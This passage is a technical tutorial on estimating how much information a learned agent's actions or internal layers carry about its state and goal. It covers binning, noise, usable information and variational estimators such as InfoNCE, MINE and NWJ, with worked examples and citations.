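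Many learned policies avoid both problems because they draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state. This randomness blurs the small differences and makes the true value finite. But researchers often switch the randomness off when they evaluate the agent, which makes the true value infinite again.

### Bins

The commonest repair is to sort the actions into bins and compute the entropy of the bin numbers. For d action dimensions and narrow bins of width w,

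H(binned A) ≈ h(A) − d log₂ w

Here h(A), the differential entropy, depends on how widely the actions spread but not on the bins. Halving the bin width w therefore adds about one bit per action dimension. A steering command spread evenly between −1 and 1 has 2 bits of entropy with bins of width 0.5, 3 bits with width 0.25 and 4 bits with width 0.125. For six independent joints with the same spread, the totals are 12, 18 and 24 bits.

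Binning measures the information in the rounded action. For the driver who steers 0.503 or 0.504, bins of width 0.01 give a sensible answer of 0 bits. But the result also depends on the position of the bin edges. If the two commands are 0.4999 and 0.5001, they fall on either side of the edge at 0.50, and the result jumps back to 0.722 bits.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) used bins to compare how much reward trained agents earned per bit. They trained two agents to solve eight simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with simple, repetitive action sequences. One agent, SPAC, earns a bonus when a neural network can predict its next action from earlier ones. The other, LZ-SAC, earns a bonus when a file-compression program can store its actions in little space. For the comparison, Saanum and colleagues ran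 50 episodes without randomness in the policy, sorted the actions into bins and divided the reward by the entropy. Their appendix gives the number of bins as 100 × |A|, with A the action space, which probably means 100 for each action dimension. SPAC earned the most reward per bit in five tasks and LZ-SAC in the other three.

Such a ranking depends on the width of the bins. Suppose one agent with two action dimensions earns 900 points using 9 bits, and another earns 770 using 7. The second ranks higher, with 110 points per bit against 100. With bins an eighth as wide, each agent gains about 6 bits, and the first ranks higher, with 60 points per bit against 59. Narrower bins would favour SPAC in the real comparison, because Saanum and colleagues found that it holds some joints at a constant value and switches others between two extremes. A constant joint contributes 0 bits at any bin width,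 and a joint with two positions contributes at most 1.

The ranking also changed when Saanum and colleagues left the policies' randomness on, which required them to subtract H(A|S). They estimated this term by sampling 1,000 actions in each state. LZ-SAC then had the best ratio in most tasks. Neither ranking is wrong, because a policy with its randomness on is a different policy. Anyone who reports reward per bit therefore needs to say which policy they measured.

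### Noise

The alternative is to add random noise to the action and measure how much information survives. A linear policy shows the effect exactly. Let A = kS + N, where the state S and the noise N are independent and normally distributed. The entropy of a normal variable with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe v). Subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the noisy action leaves

I(S;A) = ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

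where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of kS divided by the variance of N. With an SNR of 15, the agent uses ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. Halving the noise's standard deviation quarters its variance, so the SNR rises to 60 and the result to 2.97 bits. Halving it again gives 3.96. The increase approaches one bit per halving, as it does with bins, and without noise the value is infinite.

If the investigator adds noise only to get a finite number, the noise level determines the result. Geiger notes that the noise's standard deviation plays the same role as bin width, and concludes that results from different estimators are not directly comparable even when their graphs have the same axis labels. With either binning or added noise, the estimate is also no longer invariant under invertible maps. If a network's outputs are halved while the bins or the noise stay the same, the measured number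 of bits falls even though no information has been lost.

This caused a long dispute about how networks learn. Some researchers had seen the information in a network's layers rise and then fall during training, and thought this fall explained why networks cope with new data. Others saw no fall. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true value in these deterministic networks was either infinite or constant, so it could not have fallen. The binned estimates had tracked clustering. As training pushed inputs of the same class closer together, more of them landed in the same bin. In Geiger's illustration, 512 points form four equal clusters. Bins that separate the clusters but not the points within them give 2 bits, very wide bins give 0, and very narrow ones give 9.

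Goldfeld and colleagues then made the noise part of the network, adding it to every hidden neuron during training as well as measurement. The noise limits what later layers receive, so the result describes the system itself. To check that the noisy network was still a fair stand-in for an ordinary one, they trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks averaged 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and about 2,200 with 0.5. An investigator could test a policy in a similar way, raising the noise on the actions until the success rate begins to drop, to learn which differences between actions matter for the task. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) also distinguishes noise that belongs to the network from noise or binning that belongs only to the measurement.

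Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, made the bins part of the network instead. They rounded every neuron's output to a small set of values during training, so they could compute the information exactly. They concede that this moves the rounding to a different place, but the network now works with the rounded values. The fall in information was real in some networks. Among hidden layers, it appeared only in the last layer of tanh networks and never in ReLU networks. They also considered using the rounding computers already do. A 32-bit number has at most 2³² values, so the information is finite, but they expected almost no information to be lost at that precision, which would make the figure uninformative.

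The best resolution for measuring an agent's actions is one already built into the agent. If a motor accepts 256 levels, binning actions at those levels measures what reaches the motor. If the policy normally acts with noise, the investigator should keep that noise on. If neither applies, a single figure in bits is not very informative, and it is more honest to plot the estimate over several bin widths.

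### Inside the network

An investigator can also measure at an internal layer Z. If everything the policy receives passes through Z, the inequality for chains gives

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z)

and likewise I(G;A|S) ≤ I(G;Z|S). A measurement at the layer can therefore set an upper limit on the information used. The limit fails if a later layer also receives the input by another route, as it does in networks with connections that skip layers.

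The goal information in a layer is often a very loose upper limit on how much of it the agent uses. An agent that always turns left at the fork may still have a layer that copies the goal exactly, so the layer has 0.722 bits about the goal while the action has none. Goldfeld and colleagues found that, in one network trained on digits, two bins per neuron were enough to distinguish almost all of 10,000 images in every layer and throughout training. Distinguishing that many images takes about 13.3 bits, but log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits are enough to sort them into ten classes, which was the network's task.

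Estimates can violate the inequality. True values can't rise from one layer to the next in a plain feed-forward network, but Geiger describes an experiment in which the estimate for a two-neuron layer was lower than the estimate for the twelve-neuron layer after it. The narrow layer had fewer possible combinations of bins, which capped its estimate.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues propose counting only the information that a stated class of predictors can extract. Call the class V. Each predictor f assigns a probability to every value of Y, and its score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that occurred. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest score any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

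I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The class V must let a predictor ignore its input, which guarantees that the difference is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the difference can be negative for a single case, when the predictor would have done better without the input. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

At the junction with two entrances, mutual information and usable information can differ widely. Suppose a layer stores the entrance as one number and the goal as another, each +1 or −1. Together they determine the turn, so I(Z;A) is 1 bit. Let V be logistic regression, a simple predictor that gives each number a weight and adds the results. The correct turn depends on whether the two numbers match, and no weighted sum can express that. The best such predictor ignores the goal and guesses from the entrance,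 which yields only the entrance's 0.278 bits. Given the entrance, the usable information about the turn in the goal is 0, even though the agent follows its goal perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information and low usable information.

If the layer also stores the product of the two numbers, logistic regression can extract the full bit. Computing the product increases the usable information, as decrypting the secret message does. Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully explains that the new feature makes existing information easier to use without adding any, so the inequality still holds for mutual information.

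Usable information is also asymmetric. Y can be easy to predict from X even when X is practically impossible to predict from Y, so how much the goal helps predict the action no longer has to equal how much the action helps an observer predict the goal.

The measure can stay finite for deterministic networks, but this again depends on a choice of resolution. For example, Xu and colleagues analyse a class of models that predict a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½ around a linear function of the input. For this class, usable information in nats equals the variance that the linear function explains. A deterministic linear policy whose action has a variance of 1 therefore has 1 nat of usable information, or 1.44 bits. If the same action is written in units half as large, its variance is 4 and the usable information is 5.77 bits.

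The information an agent uses from a layer depends on the rest of its network, with the weights it actually has, so it can differ from the usable information measured with another predictor. A predictor more powerful than the later layers finds information they cannot extract, and a weaker one misses information they use every time, as logistic regression does at the junction. Usable information is most helpful for questions about an outside predictor, such as whether a simple monitor could tell from a layer which goal an agent is pursuing.

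### States that depend on the goal

Apart from the left-or-right label, all the representations so far describe the world first and add the goal afterwards. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that for living creatures the goal comes first. On a busy road, a person attends to the pedestrian signal when crossing but to which cars are free when hailing a taxi. An animal does not start with a correct list of state variables like the one a designer can give a chess program.

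An earlier paper by the same group, *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023), formalizes this idea by defining a goal as an order of preference over distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. All distributions that the goal ranks equally form one "telic" state (from the Greek word for an end or purpose). If you only want to reach the park, every route there belongs to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café belong to a separate state.

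A goal can divide experience more or less finely. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) treat two policies as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a threshold ε. Their example is an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to end in one region and avoid another. It can change its policy by at most 1 bit per time step, measured as the KL divergence from its default policy rather than from its averaged policy. When the desired region moves from 2 to 2.5, even the nearest successful policy is beyond this limit, so their algorithm adds an intermediate state that the agent can reach first. A coarser division gives fewer states, but an agent with limited capacity may be unable to reach some of them.

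A telic state already includes the actions, so an investigator who wants to use this idea for measurement has to group the situations that precede an action. The label in the last row of the table does this, but it puts the goal into S, so I(G;A|S) falls to 0 and the information is counted as state information instead. The investigator can avoid this by working out the grouping separately for each goal and then keeping every distinction that matters under at least one of them. With the goal fixed at west, the south entrance requires a left turn and the north entrance a right turn. With the goal fixed at east, the turns are reversed but the two groups are the same. S is then the entrance, and the values are again 0.278 and 0.722.

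A second drawback is that the investigator must know the goal before measuring how much the agent depends on it. Suppose a walker goes past the café when it is open and straight to the park when it is closed. An investigator who assumes that only the park matters records every route as the same outcome and finds that the walker uses 0 bits of information about opening hours.

The goal could itself be inferred from behaviour, and Amir and colleagues tried this with rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. They looked for the weights on larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side that best matched each rat's choices. To guard against finding a goal in any behaviour, they repeated the fit on simulated rats that chose at random. The real rats' weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than the simulated rats'. This supports the inferred goals, but only among combinations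 of three preferences that the researchers chose in advance. They also acknowledge that their approach moves the problem of representation to the possible observations and actions, which it takes as given.

Grouping states by the goal is safer when estimating required information than when estimating used information. Suppose that, under a single goal, each action has the same utility in one state as in another. Any policy that treats the two states differently can be replaced by its average over them, which earns the same utility and uses no more information about the state. Merging the states therefore leaves the minimum of I(S;A) unchanged. But an actual agent may still behave differently in the two states, perhaps turning its head towards a red wall and away from a blue one, and merging them omits the extra information it uses to do so.

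## Computing the information used when the policy can be queried

Many policy networks return a probability for every action before the agent picks one. If there are only a few actions, an investigator can put these probabilities into the formula for I(S;A), the average KL divergence of the policy in each state from the policy averaged over states. This needs no critic, the extra network that some methods train to estimate information from samples. The result cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 4.17 bits for the 18 joystick actions of an Atari console.

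1. Run the agent for many episodes and record N states.
2. Query the network for its action probabilities in each recorded state. If the agent always takes the most probable action, replace that action's probability with 1 and the others with 0.
3. Average the N distributions, action by action. This estimates the averaged policy.
4. Compute the KL divergence of each of the N distributions from that average.
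5. Take the mean of the N divergences.

If the goal is fixed, the mean estimates I(S;A). If the goal varies and each query includes the goal the agent was pursuing at the time, the mean estimates the total information, I(S,G;A).

At the original fork, the recorded inputs differ only in their goals. Suppose the goal is left in four of five recorded inputs and right in the fifth, and the agent goes the wrong way 10% of the time. The averaged policy then goes left with probability 0.74 and right with probability 0.26. The agent's policy diverges from this average by 0.116 bits when the goal is left and 1.324 bits when it is right. The mean over the five inputs is 0.358 bits, as before.

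### Why the estimate comes out too low

Those five goals happened to match the true frequencies exactly. Usually they don't, and the error has a predictable direction. Write p for the true averaged policy, p̂ for the average over the N recorded states and Î for the estimate. For any sample,

mean of KL(π(·|sᵢ) ‖ p) = Î + KL(p̂ ‖ p)

The left-hand side is correct on average because it uses the true p. Î is therefore too low on average by the mean of KL(p̂‖p), which is never negative. The bias arises because the sampled average p̂ is computed from the sampled policies, so it is closer to them than the true average p is.

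For small deviations, KL(p̂‖p) is about ½ Σ (p̂(a) − p(a))² / p(a) nats. With independent states, the expected squared deviation is the variance of π(a|S) divided by N. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean p(a) has a variance of at most p(a)(1 − p(a)), so for m actions

expected shortfall ≤ about (1/2N) Σ (1 − p(a)) = (m − 1)/(2N) nats

A deterministic policy reaches this limit, and a policy with some randomness stays below it. For 18 actions and 1,000 independent states, the limit is 0.0085 nats, or 0.012 bits.

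Successive states in an episode are correlated, so each adds less to the effective sample size N than an independent state would. An agent that plays 100 episodes of 1,000 steps produces 100,000 states, but if its behaviour hardly changes within an episode, the effective N is closer to 100 and the shortfall can reach 0.12 bits.

The same problem arises in evaluating image generators. The Inception Score compares a classifier's label probabilities for each generated image with the average over all images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) shows that the logarithm of this score is the mutual information between image and label, and gives essentially the recipe above for estimating it. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, proved that this estimate is too low by an amount that depends on the generator, so using the same number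 of images for two generators doesn't make the comparison fair. Likewise, at equal N, the estimate is too low by more bits for a deterministic policy than for one that acts with some randomness.

Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to compute the score at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample, since the error is nearly proportional to 1/N. The simplest version uses two sizes:

corrected estimate = 2 × (estimate from N) − (estimate from N/2)

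For the agent that always turns correctly at the fork, 50 sampled goals give 0.707 bits on average and 25 give 0.692. The corrected value is 2 × 0.707 − 0.692 = 0.722, which matches the true value. When the data come from long episodes, the investigator should halve the set of episodes instead of the set of states, so that the smaller sample has the same correlations.

Extrapolation does not reduce random error. An estimate from a single sample of 50 goals misses the true value by about 0.11 bits in either direction, far more than the 0.014 bits of bias. But averaging many estimates reduces the random error and not the bias, so correcting the bias matters for the next measurement, which makes a separate estimate from a small sample in every state.

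### Asking what the agent would do under other goals

Computing I(G;A|S) requires the policy averaged over goals in each state, but a recorded episode contains only one goal for each state. The investigator can instead draw K goals for each recorded state, query the policy under each goal, and average the K action distributions. The estimate of I(G;A|S) is the mean KL divergence of the K distributions from their average, averaged over the recorded states.

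The earlier limit applies with K in place of N. For 4 actions and K = 10, the shortfall can reach 3/20 = 0.15 nats, or about 0.2 bits. Recording a million states doesn't reduce this shortfall, because every state has the same bias. Using K = 300 lowers the limit to 0.007 bits but requires 300,000 queries for 1,000 states. If the goals are few enough to list, the investigator can eliminate the sampling error by querying them all and weighting each by its probability.

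### Which goals to draw

The K goals must come from p(g|s), the distribution of goals among the times the agent was in state s. Drawing them from the overall distribution p(g), which is an easy mistake, gives a different quantity whenever the state reveals something about the goal. Hyeon and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, in which the policy given the state and only part of the goal is the average of the policies for the goals that remain possible, each weighted by its probability given the state and the known part of the goal.

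Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to reveal their goals to a partner or conceal them from a rival. Their formula for I(G;A|S) takes states from episodes in which the agent pursues its goal, but averages the policy over p(g). *InfoBot* defines its default policy in the same way. Writing π₀ for this average over p(g), the formula gives

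mean of KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ π₀(·|s)) = I(G;A|S) + mean of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s))

The last term is zero only if averaging over p(g) and over p(g|s) produces the same policy in every visited state. Otherwise the result is too high.

Drawing goals from p(g|s) and from p(g) gives different results just after the agent turns at the fork. Suppose the agent always turns correctly, and would turn round if someone changed its goal while it was in an arm. With goals drawn from p(g|s), the result is 0 in both arms, because the agent's position already reveals its goal. With goals drawn from p(g), the averaged policy in the left arm is to walk on with probability 0.8 and turn round with probability 0.2.

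| Where the agent is | Average over p(g\|s) | Average over p(g) |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Left arm, one step after the turn | 0 | 0.322 |
| Right arm, one step after the turn | 0 | 2.322 |
| Mean over both arms, one step after the turn | 0 | 0.722 |

Each further step adds 0.722 bits to the last column. After ten steps in the arms, the sum is 7.22 bits higher, although the goal's entropy is only 0.722 bits. The mean per step can also exceed 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If the right arm is four times as long as the left, the agent spends half its time after the turn in each arm, and the mean is 1.322 bits per step.

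This affects *InfoBot*'s search for "decision states", the places where an agent needs its goal. In its example of a T-shaped maze, *InfoBot* counts only the junction as a decision state. With the default policy defined over p(g), the right arm would score higher than the junction.

Drawing goals from p(g) instead measures how differently the agent would act if someone replaced its goal in its current state. This is an interventional quantity, because it depends on combinations of state and goal that the agent's own behaviour never produces. To compute it as a proper mutual information, the investigator must use fresh draws from p(g) both for the average policy and for the policies compared with it. The result is then 0.722 bits in either arm and cannot exceed 1 bit. An engineer who wants to redirect a robot halfway through a task needs this number. But a network trained only on its own successful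 runs may never have been in the left arm with a right-hand goal, so its response there may be arbitrary.

If the states can be listed, an investigator can compute p(g|s) from visit counts. Strouse and colleagues do this for another part of their method, multiplying p(g) by the frequency of s under goal g and dividing by the overall frequency of s. If the states are camera images, the investigator can train a classifier to predict the goal from the state, but the classifier's errors then affect the result.

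The policy can supply the goal weights for the sum over an episode, which conditions on all earlier states and actions. The weights start at p(g). After each action, every goal's weight is multiplied by the probability the policy gave that action under that goal, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it is exact if the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. For the agent that errs 10% of the time, a left turn raises the probability of the left-hand goal from 0.8 to 0.973.

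### Continuous actions and sequences of tokens

A policy for a robot arm usually returns a probability density, often a normal distribution, and a language model returns a probability for any text it might produce. In both cases the investigator can evaluate π(a|s) for a particular action but cannot sum over all actions. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give two formulas for this situation. Take K independent states, draw one action aᵢ in each state sᵢ, and evaluate every action's density in every state. Then

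lower bound = mean of log₂ [ π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ π(aᵢ|sⱼ) ) ]

upper bound = mean of log₂ [ π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / ( (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ π(aᵢ|sⱼ) ) ]

The two estimates differ only in whether the denominator includes the state in which the agent took the action. Including it keeps the denominator at or above π(aᵢ|sᵢ)/K, so the result cannot exceed log₂ K. Without it, the denominator comes only from states unrelated to aᵢ and may be far too small. Both estimates are bounds only on average, so the estimate from a single batch may not be a valid bound. To estimate I(G;A|S), the investigator keeps the state fixed and draws K goals from p(g|s) instead of K states.

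The upper bound is a special case of an older one by David Barber and Felix Agakov. For any distribution q(a),

mean of KL(π(·|s) ‖ q) = I(S;A) + KL(p ‖ q)

so replacing the averaged policy with anything else can only raise the result. This is also why averaging over p(g) gives too high a value for I(G;A|S).

At the fork, we can compute Poole and colleagues' two bounds for an agent that errs 10% of the time and for a driver that steers to −1 for left or +1 for right, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1.

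| Agent | K | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs 10% of the time | 10 | 0.319 | 0.358 | 0.404 |
| Errs 10% of the time | 100 | 0.354 | 0.358 | 0.362 |
| Steers left or right with little noise | 10 | 0.639 | 0.722 | 8.4 |
| Steers left or right with little noise | 100 | 0.715 | 0.722 | 0.729 |

The 8.4 bits come almost entirely from rare batches. About 2.7% of the time, the driver's own goal is on the right and the other nine are all on the left. The denominator is then the density of a right turn under a policy that turns left, and the logarithm is about 289 bits. Without noise, it would be infinite. Most batches of ten contain no such case, so an investigator who looked at only a few could easily miss the problem.

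The lower and upper bounds are therefore useful together when the information is small compared with log₂ K and the actions taken in different states overlap. Poole and colleagues recommend combining them when the information is small, and report that the upper bound has large bias and variance in small batches. If an agent has 1,000 equally likely destinations and steers differently for each, the true information is about 10 bits. With K = 100, the lower bound cannot exceed 6.64 bits, and the upper bound mainly reflects how thin the tails of the noise are.

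Zhou and colleagues trained some policies that return a normal distribution with a fixed variance. These bounds apply directly to such policies if the investigator can draw goals from p(g|s). The result would still depend on the chosen variance.

#### Replacing the averaged policy with a simpler distribution

Choosing q by hand avoids the need for large batches. In *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) penalized agents for using information about the state. For q, they replaced the averaged policy with a single normal distribution, whose mean and variance they update to match the average as the agent acts. They argue that this distribution approaches the true average with enough experience. Its mean and variance do approach the correct values, but its shape generally doesn't, because an average of normal distributions is generally not normal.

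For the driver at the fork, the averaged policy has two narrow peaks, one at −1 and one at +1. Its variance is 0.65, against 0.01 for the policy under either goal. Approximating the averaged policy with a single normal distribution gives ½ log₂ 65 = 3.01 bits, more than four times the true 0.722. This is badly wrong as a measurement, but it may do no harm as a training penalty, since lowering an upper limit on the information still limits the information.

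A neural network can fit the two peaks. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) trains one to represent the averaged policy, but it uses states from a replay buffer, which stores past experience. Some of those states come from earlier versions of the policy, so the fitted average may not match the current agent's.

Sometimes an investigator has only logged actions and a network trained to imitate them. A second bound by Barber and Agakov then works from below:

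I(S;A) ≥ mean of log₂ [ q(a|s) / p(a) ]

Here q(a|s) is the imitating network and p(a) is the true averaged policy. The bound falls below the true information by the average KL divergence of the real policy from the imitation, so a poor imitation makes the agent seem to use less information than it does. Ma, Kang and colleagues (2022) start from this bound to train agents on recorded data in *Mutual Information Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

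The guarantee no longer holds if p(a) is also an approximation. *PoLAR* (2026), which studies compact codes for robot actions, reports how much better a fitted network predicts held-out actions from the codes than a baseline distribution does without them. An imperfect network lowers this figure and an imperfect baseline raises it, so the figure could be too low or too high.

### Language models

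A language model's action can be a whole text, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *UpSkill* (2026) trains a model to answer differently depending on a numbered "skill" in its input. The reward divides each token's probability under the chosen skill by its average probability over all skills, then sums the logarithms of these ratios. The average gives every skill equal weight at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed which skill is in use, so the result can differ from one computed by averaging the probabilities of whole texts.

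Suppose there are two equally likely skills, and the model always writes "yes" under one and "no" under the other, whatever it has already written. Summing the scores of three tokens gives 3 bits, although identifying the skill takes only 1. Multiplying the token probabilities for each skill before averaging across skills gives the correct value of 1 bit. Counting the same information repeatedly may be acceptable in a training reward, but the sum does not estimate the mutual information between the skill and the text.

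He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, compute whole-text probabilities correctly. They study systems in which a small language model summarizes a long document and a larger one answers a question from the summary. To estimate how much information the summary Z carries about the document X, given the question Q, they take 20 documents from each of three of their datasets and generate 20 summaries of each document. For every summary, they compute the log-probability given its own document and subtract the logarithm of its average probability over all 20 documents.

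This estimator fits the approach described here because it is the lower bound of Poole et al. with several actions per input. Its denominator includes the summary's own document, so on average the estimate is too low for any wider population of documents, although He et al. call it unbiased. They also prove that it cannot exceed log N, which for 20 documents is 3.00 nats, or 4.32 bits, just enough to tell which of the 20 a summary came from.

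Several of the models tested by He and colleagues reach the estimate's upper limit. On synthetic patient records, the estimates level off at the largest sizes of two model families, and on financial reports they level off at only 3 billion parameters. At the limit, the estimate cannot distinguish a good summary from a better one. A summarizer with 7 billion parameters conveys 5.5 times as many bits per token as one with 1.5 billion, but its summaries are also 4.6 times as concise, so most of the gain probably comes from their shorter length.

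A summary can also score at the ceiling and still be wrong. One summary that He and colleagues list as an error names the patient, Alan Fisher, but gives 1995 as the year of a heart diagnosis made by 1989. If none of the other 19 records is about him, his name alone may identify the document and bring the score close to the full 4.32 bits.

The question raises the same difficulty as the state did for goals. It asks about Alan Fisher by name, so anyone who has read it already knows whose record the summary will describe. I(X;Z|Q) should therefore compare only documents that could plausibly accompany that question. He et al. average over the whole pool, so their figure measures how the summary would change if someone swapped in another patient's record. That may be a reasonable test of whether a model reads its document, but it is an interventional quantity rather than I(X;Z|Q).

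He and colleagues found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters can assign high probability to nonsensical text, so for most of their results they took the probabilities from a different model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The bound still holds because Poole and colleagues' proof allows any function to score the pairs, but a poor scorer makes it looser. In He and colleagues' tests, three such substitute models shifted the estimates up or down by a roughly constant amount and did not change the trend with model size. He and colleagues also set small negative estimates to zero, which can raise averages when the information is close to zero.

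On one collection of web pages, higher estimates went with better predictions of the correct answers. The correlation between the estimated information and the predictor's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was −0.84. This supports using the method to rank summarizers that score below the ceiling. More documents would raise the ceiling for measuring absolute numbers of bits, but each extra bit requires doubling the number of documents. The upper bound is unlikely to help because it can be very large. If a 100-token summary is on average 1 nat per token less likely under every wrong document, leaving out the summary's own document gives a bound of 144 bits.

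## Estimating the information used from samples alone

The formulas for a policy the investigator can query all contain π(a|s), the probability the policy gives to action a in state s. That probability is often unavailable. A log of human driving records what the drivers saw and did, but not what else they might have done. The provider of a closed language model may return only text. A hidden layer produces a single vector for each input, not a distribution, and a recording of a robot's whole path may leave out the commands that caused it. In these cases the investigator has only pairs (x, a), where x is the state, the goal or both, and a is the action, the vector or the path.

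When a closed model picks from a few options, the investigator can ask it the same question many times and use the answer frequencies as probabilities. The resulting information estimate tends to be too high, because it counts random variation in the answers as an effect of the question. With four options and 100 repeats per question, the excess is about 3/200 nats, or 0.02 bits. This method fails when answers are long or when the logged situations never recur.

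### Matched pairs and shuffled pairs

Mutual information is itself a KL divergence:

I(X;A) = KL( p(x,a) ‖ p(x)p(a) )

The recorded pairs are samples from p(x,a). Shuffling the actions among the inputs gives samples from p(x)p(a), in which the action is independent of the input. A critic is a network T(x,a) that scores each pair, and training raises the scores of recorded pairs and lowers those of shuffled pairs.

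To turn the scores into an estimate, take any critic and multiply the shuffled distribution by e^T, then divide by Z, the mean of e^T over shuffled pairs, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. Call the result q_T. Writing out the logarithms gives

KL( p(x,a) ‖ q_T ) = I(X;A) − [ matched mean of T − ln Z ]

The left-hand side is never negative, so the bracket can never exceed the true information. This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, and MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a network to make it as large as possible:

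MINE: I(X;A) ≥ matched mean of T − ln( shuffled mean of e^T )

The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(x,a)/(p(x)p(a)), plus any constant. The results are in nats.

NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm of a mean, which is awkward to estimate from small batches. For any positive z, ln z is at most z/e. Replacing ln Z by Z/e therefore gives a lower bound that is easier to average:

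NWJ: I(X;A) ≥ matched mean of T − shuffled mean of e^(T−1)

The best critic is now the log ratio plus 1. A critic that has learned the ratio perfectly but omits the 1 gives an estimate that is 1/e nats, or 0.53 bits, too low.

InfoNCE starts from the other way of writing mutual information, as the average divergence of p(a|x) from p(a), and applies the Donsker–Varadhan bound to each input separately. In a batch of K pairs, the other actions in the batch serve as the shuffled ones:

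InfoNCE: I(X;A) ≥ mean over i of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,aᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,aⱼ) ) ]

This is Poole and colleagues' lower bound for known action densities, with e^T in place of the density. In effect, the critic has to identify which of the K actions belongs to xᵢ.

At the fork, an agent that errs 10% of the time produces four kinds of pair, and the best scores are easy to compute.

| Goal and turn | Share of matched pairs | Share of shuffled pairs | Ratio | Best score (bits) |
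|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.72 | 0.592 | 1.216 | 0.282 |
| Left, right | 0.08 | 0.208 | 0.385 | −1.379 |
| Right, left | 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.135 | −2.888 |
| Right, right | 0.18 | 0.052 | 3.462 | 1.791 |

The average score over matched pairs is 0.358 bits, the true value. A critic that is too simple, and can tell only whether the turn matches the goal and not which goal it was, would give at most 0.251 bits under the Donsker–Varadhan bound. The missing 0.107 bits are due to the critic, not the agent, but we can't tell this from the estimate alone.

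The training loop is the same for all three estimators:

1. Set aside some of the episodes for testing.
2. Draw a batch of K pairs from the rest and score them.
3. Shuffle the actions within the batch and score the new pairs.
4. Compute the chosen bound and change the network's weights to raise it.
5. After each pass through the data, freeze the weights and compute the bound on the test episodes. Stop when the test value has clearly begun to fall.

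A large network can memorize which action went with which input, and its training value then keeps rising past the true information. This is why the value on test data, with the network frozen, matters. On test data, NWJ and InfoNCE stay at or below the true information on average. MINE can exceed it on average with a finite batch, because its formula subtracts the logarithm of a sample mean, which is too low on average.

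### How each estimator goes wrong

Like the lower bound for known action densities, InfoNCE can't exceed log₂ K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128 and 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. Raising this limit by one bit requires doubling the batch, which quadruples the number of pairs to score. A batch of 1,024 already has about a million pairs. A separable critic, which encodes inputs and actions separately and takes the dot product of the two vectors, reduces the computation because its networks run only once per input and once per action.

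MINE and NWJ have no fixed ceiling, but they pay for it in variance. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that with the best possible critic and n independent shuffled pairs,

variance of NWJ ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

with I in nats. The same limit holds for MINE as n grows large.

The variance comes from chance matches among the shuffled pairs. If an agent has 1,024 equally likely destinations and takes a different action for each, the true information is 10 bits. A shuffled pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a destination with its action, and its ratio is then 1,024; all other shuffled pairs have a ratio of 0. The mean ratio over shuffled pairs therefore depends on how many match. With 1,024 shuffled pairs, there is a 37% chance of no matches, in which case NWJ gives 11.4 bits and MINE gives infinity. Exactly one match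 is also 37% likely, and both estimators then give the correct 10 bits. Two matches give 8.6 bits for NWJ and 9 for MINE. The standard deviation of NWJ is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. At 20 bits of true information and the same number of shuffled pairs, it would be at least 46 bits.

A real critic rarely gets this far, because a network cannot learn the right score for accidental matches if its training batches contain none. It learns smaller scores instead, which makes the estimate too low by a similar amount in each run, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that an estimate is right.

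Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips the scores to between −τ and τ before computing the shuffled mean. Clipping reduces the variance but loses the guarantee, because a high score still counts in full in the matched mean. For the agent with 1,024 destinations, the best critic and τ = 5 nats, SMILE converges to 12.7 bits instead of 10.

### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

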